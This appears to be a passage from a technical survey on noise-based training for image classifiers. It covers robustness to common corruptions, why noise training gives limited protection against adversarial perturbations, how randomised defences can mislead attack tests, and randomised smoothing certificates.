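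They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in photographs. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) gives a similar reason, that random changes to the low frequencies destroy the natural statistics of images.

Another possible explanation is that fog and low contrast fade the picture, whereas fog noise only adds to it. If contrast falls to a tenth, a brightness difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.05. During training with σ = 0.1, differences of this size are often random, so the network may learn to ignore them and therefore disregard what remains of a faded picture. This would explain the losses with both kinds of training noise, but it is a conjecture.

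### Similarity between training and test images

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer a simpler account, in which an augmentation helps against the corruptions it resembles. To measure resemblance, they used the features in the last hidden layer of a clean-trained network. For any change to an image, such as a rotation or added noise, they calculated how far it moves these features on average over a sample of images. They then defined the minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption c as

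$$d = \min_{a}\,\big\|\,F(a) - \bar{F}(c)\,\big\|$$

where F(a) is the average movement caused by one randomly drawn augmentation a, and F̄(c) is the average movement caused by the corruption. The minimum is over 100,000 draws, so the distance is small if even a few draws resemble the corruption.

They use the minimum because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture fell almost to zero. This agrees with Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues' finding that training with 10–20% noisy images gave most of the benefit.

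To test the measure, Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic image changes, such as rotation, shifting and solarising, which inverts bright pixels. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, error tended to be lower when the training changes were a smaller distance from the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 would mean that distance and error gave the same ranking). The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.27 for brightness. Some resemblances are not obvious. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur, and solarising adds bright pixels much as impulse noise does.

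The account explains why, in the earlier results, noise training helped far more against frosted glass than against other kinds of blur. The program that imitates frosted glass shuffles nearby pixels at random, which resembles noise to a network. Mintun and colleagues found that Patch Gaussian is close to this corruption by their measure.

Similarity only partly explains the results for fog and contrast. Neither resembles noise, which explains why noise training fails to help, but not why accuracy drops below that of a network trained without noise. Mintun and colleagues report that augmentations dissimilar to a corruption usually do little harm as long as a similar one is also present, but training with noise alone provides no similar one. The frequency account predicts the losses, so the two accounts explain more together than either does alone.

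If similarity matters this much, good scores on ImageNet-C may partly reflect augmentations that happen to resemble its 15 corruptions. Mintun and colleagues therefore created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten most unlike those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severities so that a standard ResNet50 had about the same error on the new set, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), as on the old one. Training with Patch Gaussian cut the error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 49.3%, but on the new set only from 57.7% to 56.6%.

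One of the new corruptions is brown noise, whose energy lies mostly in the low frequencies. Patch Gaussian raised the error on it from 37.5% to 38.9%. Training on one kind of noise can therefore make a network worse at handling another, as the frequency account would predict.

### Adversarial Noise Training

Rusak and colleagues tried to improve on Gaussian noise by letting a second network, the noise generator, learn which noise harms the classifier most. In their basic version, the generator draws the noise for every pixel independently. It cannot tailor the noise to a particular picture, unlike the perturbations in ordinary adversarial training. The procedure, Adversarial Noise Training, works as follows:

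1. Start with a classifier already trained on clean images.
2. Feed random normal values into the generator, a small network that transforms the values at each pixel separately. At first its output is Gaussian noise.
3. Rescale the noise to a fixed ℓ2 size and clip the noisy image to the range 0–1. The size was 135 for ImageNet, about that of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping.
4. Adjust the generator to raise the classifier's loss.
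5. Adjust the classifier to lower its loss on a batch in which 50% of the images are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator and 20% have noise from earlier versions of it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. Every third of a pass through the data, replace the generator with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier.

The earlier versions in step 5 stop the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle. Without them, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%. The replacement in step 6 stops the generator from getting stuck on one kind of noise.

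Learned noise with an ℓ2 size of only about 16 was enough to make a standard ResNet50 misclassify a typical image, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. Training with ordinary Gaussian noise raised the size of learned noise needed to 31.8. Adversarial Noise Training raised it to 95.4, even when the group trained new generators to attack the finished classifier.

This large gain in noise robustness carried over only slightly to other corruptions. Accuracy on those corruptions was 47.7%, compared with 47.1% for ordinary Gaussian noise. A simplified version, which drew its noise at random from the distributions the generator had learned, reached 47.3%. Most of the small improvement over Gaussian noise may therefore be normal variation between training runs.

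A second version lets the generator correlate the noise in neighbouring pixels, over areas up to 3 × 3. It raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, presumably because the noise then contains small flecks. Accuracy on all corruptions other than noise was 47.0%, no better than with Gaussian noise. Combining this version with stylised images, which have the texture of paintings, raised that figure to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images by two percentage points.

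On Mintun and colleagues' new corruptions, the 3 × 3 version cut the error from 57.7% to 53.9%. Most of this improvement came from one corruption, a scattering of dark pixels called blue noise sample, where the error fell from 68.6% to 35.8%. The average error on the other nine fell only from 56.5% to 55.9%. Blue noise sample was classed as unlike anything in ImageNet-C based on the distance measure, but it resembles ImageNet-C's impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a fault in the measure.

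### AugMix and combinations with noise

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a wide range of mild changes in place of noise. It passes copies of an image through three random chains of operations, such as rotating, shifting, shearing and reducing the number of brightness levels. It then blends the results with each other and with the original:

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, C_i(x)$$

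Here C₁ to C₃ are the chains, and the program draws the blending weights m and wᵢ at random. AugMix adds a consistency loss, which penalises the network when its class probabilities differ between the original and altered versions of an image.

The table below compares the accuracy of ResNet50 after different kinds of training. The last column comes from Mintun and colleagues, who trained their own standard and AugMix networks and applied the corruptions in memory.

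| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | – |
| Adversarial Noise Training, 3 × 3 | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 47.6% |

Training with Gaussian noise does better than AugMix overall only because of the noise corruptions. On images with Gaussian noise, it reaches 58% accuracy and AugMix reaches 41%. AugMix is ahead by 11 points on motion blur and 12 on contrast, and it also improves accuracy on clean images. Some of AugMix's advantage may come from using changes that resemble the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that its reduction of brightness levels looks like JPEG damage, and its overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur. But resemblance doesn't explain all of the advantage,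 because AugMix also does better on the corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose for being unfamiliar.

The two methods have different strengths, so it makes sense to combine them. Wiemann and colleagues added their interleaved noise to AugMix. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2024) combines noise with AugMix's image changes and consistency loss, and also blends pairs of different training images and their labels. It blends the images either as pixels or as features inside the network, and applies both additive and multiplicative noise to the blend.

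With a ResNet50, NoisyMix reached 52.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C, four points more than AugMix. When the noise corruptions were excluded, it reached 52.4%, about two points more than AugMix. Its accuracy on clean images was 77.6%. To find out what each part of NoisyMix contributed, Erichson and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with different parts switched on.

| Other parts in use | CIFAR-100-C accuracy without noise injection | With noise injection |
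|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 49.5% |
| Blending of image pairs | 53.2% | 58.7% |
| AugMix changes and consistency loss | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| All of these | 69.3% | 71.9% |

Adding noise to AugMix's image changes and consistency loss did not improve average performance on corrupted images, but it gave a 2.6-point improvement when the network also trained on blended pairs. With all these methods combined, noise lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. The averages for corrupted images include noise corruptions, so the benefit for unrelated corruptions could be smaller.

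A consistency loss can also work with noise alone. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* proposes training on

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\delta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\big\|\,q(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where q(x) is the list of class probabilities and σ varies at random between 0 and a maximum. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two lists of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. The label applies only to the clean image. The noisy image just has to receive the same answer as the clean one, whatever that answer is.

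For weak noise, the average divergence is approximately the same penalty on input gradients that ordinary noise augmentation produces. In practice, the difference is that the engineer can use λ to strengthen the penalty without making the noise stronger. The two methods differ more when the noise is strong. If noise hides the detail that determines the class, the network can reduce the consistency loss by becoming less confident on the clean image too.

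The method improved robustness to shot, impulse and speckle noise by 4.2–18.4% over adversarial training and diverse augmentation methods. These noise types were absent from training but are closely related to Gaussian noise. Combining the method with diverse augmentations improved robustness to all common corruptions by 3.7%.

### Large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used networks trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR. Models trained on far larger collections are more robust to begin with. Mintun and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet50, trained on a huge set of loosely labelled images. Its error on ImageNet-C was 38.1%, lower than that of any ResNet50 in their comparison, including those trained with the strongest augmentations. Its error on the new corruptions was almost the same, at 39.2%, whereas every augmentation method they tested did worse on these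 than on ImageNet-C. The ResNeXt-101's robustness came mainly from its size and training data, not from noise or other augmentations.

Noise training may still make such models more robust, but the evidence is weak. In Wiemann and colleagues' work, training with interleaved Gaussian noise lowered a pretrained vision transformer's average error on ImageNet-C by about three points, but that average includes the noise corruptions, and the network's errors were unusually high even without noise training. ImageNet-C is also a poor test for models trained on web images, which Li and colleagues found already contain similar damage.

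Robustness gained during pretraining can persist after fine-tuning on another task. Erichson and colleagues fine-tuned several ImageNet-trained ResNet50 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. The one pretrained with NoisyMix correctly classified 60.3% of images with noise corruptions, compared with 48.8% for the one with standard pretraining. The difference was much smaller on the other corruptions, at 88.9% compared with 86.5%.

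## Why noise training gives limited protection against adversarial perturbations

Noise training protects much less against changes computed by an attacker than against random noise. A network can correctly classify 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph and still misclassify the photograph after an attacker's change 24 times smaller than the noise. Ford and colleagues used a simple geometric model to explain how this can happen.

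### The half-space model

A linear classifier, such as the logistic regression described earlier, has a flat decision boundary. For a correctly classified image x₀, the errors are therefore all the points on the far side of that boundary, a region called a half-space.

Let d be the distance from x₀ to the boundary, and let u be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. Gaussian noise δ causes an error only if its component along u is larger than d. That component, u·δ, is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate in noise is therefore

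$$\mu = \mathbb{P}(u\cdot\delta > d) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

and solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal probability function used earlier.

If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The noise is far longer, about 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. In an image with only three values, the same noise would have a length of about 0.17 and would usually be too short to reach the error.

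Random noise spreads over all 3,072 directions, and only a length of about 0.1 points towards or away from the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into that direction. If all the weights are equally large, changing each value by 0.23/55.4, or about 0.004, is enough to reach the boundary. This is roughly one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

The formula also shows how slowly the nearest error recedes as the classifier improves in noise. These are the distances for σ = 0.1:

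| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

A common test on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.5. To withstand them all, a linear classifier could misclassify at most about 3 in 10 million copies of an image with noise at σ = 0.1. Noise-trained networks have much higher error rates. For about 40% of test images, Ford and colleagues' σ = 0.1 network misclassified at least 1 in 1,000 noisy copies. The linear model predicts that each of these images has an error within an ℓ2 distance of 0.31.

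Training with stronger noise would move the decision boundary farther from the image in proportion to σ if the error rate stayed the same, but the error rate rises with the noise. For ImageNet, Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be at a distance of more than 5 from the original image. Changes smaller than 5 are almost invisible in ImageNet photographs.

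### Comparison with real networks

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still held. For each test image, they found the noise strength that produced a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the image in small steps to raise the loss while keeping the total change within a size limit. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts.

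Noise training and adversarial training both made the networks tolerate more noise and increased the distance from an image to the nearest error. Noise training improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network also departed most from the formula, with its nearest errors further away than its performance in noise would suggest.

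For a single image, the formula gives only a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest error. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 from the original photograph, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance the formula predicts for the poodle label.

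### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Part of the argument needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Let E be the set of all misclassified images, and let μ be the share of noisy copies of x₀ that fall in E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, gives for any distance ε

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{a noisy copy lies within } \epsilon \text{ of } E\big) \ \ge\ \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

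If μ is below ½, setting ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side exactly ½, so at least half of the noisy copies are within that distance of an error. The linear model gives the same expression because half-spaces are the best case. Of all regions that contain a given share of the noisy copies, a half-space is the farthest from the rest, much as a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area.

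Ford and colleagues compared five networks with this bound by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The median distances to the nearest errors were already close to the maximum the bound allows. A network can therefore move errors much further from noisy images only by making fewer errors on them.

The theorem limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error, but it sets no such limit for the clean image, which sits at the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. A classifier could be right about everything within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 photograph and wrong about everything beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside that ball. A typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean photograph would be 5.71 from one. The claim that errors in noise imply adversarial examples near clean photographs therefore depends on the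 measurements, which found that real decision boundaries look roughly flat.

The bound also does not guarantee that errors are far away when the error rate in noise is low, because a thin region of misclassified images can pass very close to the photograph while random noise almost never lands in it. Noise training would therefore hardly ever produce an example from that region, but an attacker who follows the gradient might find it in a few steps.

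### The exception of handwritten digits

The link between robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations does not hold on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Ford and colleagues tested a network that Madry and colleagues had made resistant to small ℓ∞ perturbations by adversarial training. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, this network classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When noise turned a fifth of the pixels black, it classified 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

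The likely reason is that nearly all MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white. A network can set every value below 0.5 to black and every value above it to white, which erases any perturbation smaller than 0.5 per pixel. Its decision boundary is then far from flat. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 still raises about 5% of black pixels above 0.5, and the threshold turns them white. Thresholding would not work on photographs, which contain many intermediate shades.

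### How much protection noise training gives

Adversarial training replaces the average over random noise with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

At each step, the program attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly.

The earlier logistic example, with ‖w‖ = 2 and a margin of 1, shows how much the two objectives differ. Noise with σ = 0.5 raised the average loss by 0.094, because shifts towards the boundary and away from it partly cancelled. An adversarial perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 always points towards the boundary, so it cuts the margin to zero and raises the loss by 0.380, about four times as much. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise would have an ℓ2 length of about 28, compared with 0.5 for the adversarial perturbation.

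Rusak and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks trained in different ways, mainly to check that noise training had not made them more vulnerable. They used up to 200 steps per attack, and raising the limit from 100 to 200 had made little difference.

| Training of ResNet50 | Clean images | ℓ2 attack, size 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, size 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
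| Adversarial Noise Training | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training improved accuracy under attack by 8 to 10 points without reducing accuracy on clean images, but the attacks were extremely weak. The ℓ∞ attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step. The usual limit for ImageNet, 4/255, is about 16 times larger. The noise-trained network still lost 47 points under this attack. The adversarially trained network lost only 2, but its accuracy on clean images was almost 15 points lower.

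Noise training helped more on MNIST. It raised accuracy from 55.8% to 73.6% against perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, and from 73.2% to 89.2% against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5.

Stronger attacks on colour photographs can remove the protection completely. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks. The table gives its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that the tester doesn't need to tune.

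| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack | Time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 3 seconds |
| Random uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 3 seconds |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 30 seconds |

The training noise was weak, at about 0.03 per pixel, so this comparison does not show what stronger noise could do.

Zhang and colleagues also report that adversarial training gives the best robustness to random noise, "for free". However, their measure counts only the images that each network classified correctly before any noise was added. With uniform noise of up to 0.12 per pixel, the adversarially trained network still classified 94.9% of these images correctly, compared with 85.3% for a network trained with Gaussian noise. But the noise-trained network was more accurate on clean images, and multiplying each figure by clean accuracy shows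 that both networks classified about 80% of all test images correctly. With noise of up to 0.03, the same calculation gives 92.8% for the noise-trained network and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one.

### Adversarial training and common corruptions

Robustness to attacks is different from robustness to corruptions, and adversarial training does not always help with corruptions such as fog and blur. Rusak and colleagues found that it cut ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, although Ford and colleagues had more favourable results on CIFAR-10-C.

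| Test images | ImageNet-C, standard | ImageNet-C, adversarial | CIFAR-10-C, standard | CIFAR-10-C, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 39.2% | 29.1% | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Shot noise | 27.0% | 19.1% | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Frosted glass | 26.8% | 30.8% | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 74.0% | 85.3% |
| JPEG compression | 53.4% | 56.3% | 77.2% | 85.4% |
| Brightness | 68.0% | 51.1% | 94.0% | 87.1% |
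| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 90.4% | 72.7% |

The two studies' results are more similar by corruption type than on average. On both datasets, adversarial training improved accuracy on frosted glass, pixelation and compression, and reduced it on fog, contrast and brightness. Noise training produced a similar pattern, but its losses on ImageNet were much smaller. The results differ mainly on noise, where the CIFAR-10 network gained more than 20 points and the ImageNet network lost 8.

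Part of the loss on ImageNet-C occurred because adversarial training made the network less accurate in general. It lowered accuracy by about 15 points on clean images, compared with 10 on corrupted ones. This general loss cannot explain the steep drop in fog. A larger ResNet152, which another group had trained adversarially, was almost as accurate as its standard counterpart on Gaussian noise (35.2% compared with 35.7%), but its accuracy in fog was only 4.6%, compared with 49.1% for the standard network.

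Ford and colleagues recommend testing every proposed defence on common corruptions, since an attack score alone would not reveal such failures.

### Noise inside the network

Some defences add noise inside the network, to its weights or activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next), and keep it on at prediction time. The network must also be trained with this noise. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that test-time noise with σ = 0.02 reduced a network trained without noise to random guessing. Training with noise restored accuracy, and increasing σ to 0.07 improved robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images.

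Choosing a noise strength for every layer by hand is impractical. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let the network learn the strengths instead. For each value v in a layer, their method computes

$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha\,\eta$$

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's values, and α is a strength that the layer learns along with its weights. With ordinary training, α shrank to almost nothing in every layer, because noise raises the loss and training removes whatever raises the loss. With adversarial training, several early layers kept a substantial amount of noise.

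Rakin and colleagues then attacked the networks on CIFAR-10 using seven-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. All the networks in the table had adversarial training.

| Place of the noise in ResNet-20 | Accuracy under attack, noise on | Accuracy under attack, noise off |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 39.1% |
| Weights | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| Input of the network | 43.3% | 34.9% |
| Outputs of the layers | 43.8% | 33.9% |

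Noise in the weights appeared to add almost 7 points to accuracy under attack. But when the researchers switched the noise off at test time, that accuracy fell below that of the network trained without noise. In this small network, the whole gain therefore depended on randomness during the test, and the learned weights were no more robust. In the deeper ResNet-56, accuracy with the noise switched off was slightly higher than the baseline, at 41.6% compared with 40.1%.

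Rakin and colleagues argued that the randomness protected the network rather than only disrupting the attack. Their defence showed none of the usual signs that an attack is failing, and it still outperformed ordinary adversarial training when they increased the attack to 100 steps.

### How randomness distorts an attack test

PGD changes each pixel in a direction set by the gradient. In a randomised network, the gradient differs with every draw of noise. The attacker needs the average gradient, but a single draw gives that average plus a random error that may be much larger.

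Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 1 and the random error in a single noise draw has a standard deviation of 4. The gradient from one draw then has the right sign only 60% of the time. If the attacker changes every pixel by the same amount, the wrong changes cancel most of the right ones, and the attack has about 20% of its full effect. Averaging 25 draws cuts the random error to a fifth, so the sign is right 89% of the time and the attack has about 79% of its full effect. The network is equally vulnerable in both cases, but testing it with the single-draw attack would make it look much safer.

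Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the remedy, called expectation over transformation. At every step, the attacker averages the gradient over T draws z₁ to z_T of the defence's randomness:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(f(x,z),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(x,z_t),y\big)$$

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) used this method to retest parametric noise injection. They trained ResNet50 on 100 ImageNet classes and DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on all 1,000. The table gives each model's accuracy under ten-step PGD with noise added to the weights, using one learned noise strength per layer. The averaged attack used 25 noise draws for ResNet50 and 5 for DeiT-S.

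| Network and ℓ∞ limit | No noise | Noise, single-draw attack | Noise, averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Under the averaged attack, the networks were less robust with the noise than without it. The same happened in all 16 versions that Popovic and colleagues tried. Accuracy on clean images rose in all 16, so the noise may have traded robustness for this accuracy.

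This result also undermines a popular checklist. Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs that a defence is merely blocking the attack's gradients:

- A one-step attack works better than a many-step attack.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
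- Raising the size limit does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack used to test a defence may not be working properly, and warned that the list might be incomplete. Other researchers still began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Parametric noise injection showed none of the signs but failed anyway.

Approximate gradients, like randomness, can produce misleading results. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examined BaRT, a defence that applies random transformations to the image before classification. Some of these transformations have no usable gradient, so the original test used an approximation. An attack with exact gradients showed that the earlier results were too optimistic.

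Testing with a single attack can also greatly overstate robustness. One method in PRBench trains on the most damaging of many random noise samples. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 33.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but its accuracy was zero under both AutoAttack and a second gradient attack with a different objective.

In a sound test, the tester adapts the attack to the particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works and how it draws its noise. The gradient should pass through every part of the system, and the tester should increase the number of noise draws, attack steps and random starting points until accuracy stops falling. Several attacks are better than one, and at least one should work without gradients. The most informative comparison is with the same network trained in the same way but without noise, because it shows what the noise contributes.

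The tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. If an altered image fools a randomised classifier on 20% of draws, it will usually fail in a single trial. But an attacker who can submit the image five times, with fresh noise each time, has a 67% chance of getting through at least once.

Ford and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise as a quick preliminary check of a defence. They tried this on several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in noise. The check is not conclusive on its own, because the MNIST network would have failed it despite resisting small attacks.

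Randomness can still offer some protection. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) tested noise-injected networks against attacks that used averaged gradients and found that the networks remained competitive, depending on how much noise they used. Averaging a classifier's output over strong noise limits how quickly that output can change as the input changes, which is also why randomised smoothing can prove that a prediction is stable within a certain radius.

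### Structured noise

Noise in most defences is independent from one value to the next. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, asked whether correlated noise would work better, partly because the activity of brain cells varies in correlated ways. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network and record the activations of one layer for clean images and for altered versions of them, such as blurred or attacked ones.
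2. Calculate the covariance of the differences, which describes how the alteration moves the activations together.
3. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, scaled to a chosen overall strength.
4. Freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the later layers on clean images.

The noise is strongest in the directions where the alteration moves the activations. The retrained layers learn to ignore those directions without receiving an altered image.

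The researchers tested a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. In the table, independent noise has the same average variance as structured noise.

| Alteration of the test images | Structured noise | Independent noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 30% | 28% |
| Low contrast | 49% | 16% | 23% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% |
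| AutoPGD attack, limit 0.16 | 33% | 4% | 0% |

The gains on blur and rotation are large, and a weak attack cannot have inflated them because these alterations don't use gradients. But the gains depend on knowing the alteration in advance, since noise based on one natural alteration usually gave little or no protection against another. Noise based on one attack transferred much better to other attacks.

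The attack results call for more caution, because Preble and colleagues describe no attack that averages over the noise. Even without such an attack, adversarial training did better than structured noise, reaching 74% under PGD with a limit of 0.1, compared with 57%. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the input also generally did better than structured noise against weak and moderate attacks. In a smaller experiment with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, structured noise again did better than independent noise, but Preble and colleagues did not compare it with adversarial training. They present the method as a proof of concept.

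### Adversarial robustness in 2025 and 2026

The strongest published results still come from adversarial training and methods built on it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each category and the average clean accuracy that robust models lose relative to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

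| Dataset and attack limit | Clean accuracy of the best model | Its accuracy under attack | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

In Bunzel's ImageNet comparison, the best robust model was 12 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so later progress may be missing from the table.

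*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured another group of RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images, also with a limit of 4/255. Eleven of them scored between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack. Under 100 steps of PGD alone, each scored 2 to 6 points higher, so the choice of attack matters even for networks without randomness.

All these scores apply only to faint changes made by an attacker within a fixed limit. They do not cover someone who wears specially printed eyeglass frames to fool a face recogniser, because the frames change a small part of the picture by a large amount.

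## Randomised smoothing: using noise to prove stability

A network's measured accuracy under attack may fall if someone finds a stronger attack. Randomised smoothing provides an accuracy figure that no attack can lower, as long as the attacker's change to the image stays within a stated ℓ2 size. It uses noise at prediction time as well as in training. The program classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label.

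An image may lie very close to a thin region of errors, but a small shift barely alters the mix of labels across a whole cloud of noisy copies. An engineer can therefore calculate how far the image would have to move before another label could win. If f is the original network, or base classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta) = c\big)$$

where δ is Gaussian noise of strength σ. Lecuyer and colleagues first derived a guarantee of this kind from the mathematics of data privacy, under the name PixelDP. Cohen and colleagues then proved the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify.

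### From votes to a certificate

To certify one image, Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for A's true share of the votes, using a method that sets the limit too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the limit is above ½, return A and a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

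Step 2 needs new copies because a label that won the first vote may have won partly by luck, which would inflate its share.

The radius comes from their theorem. If A receives at least a share p_A of the votes and every other label receives at most p_B, then g returns A for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 = 1.16.

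In practice, p_A has to be the confidence limit rather than the observed share. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies receive label A, the limit is about 0.989 and the radius is 1.145. If 99 of 100 copies do, the limit is only about 0.911 and the radius falls to 0.67.

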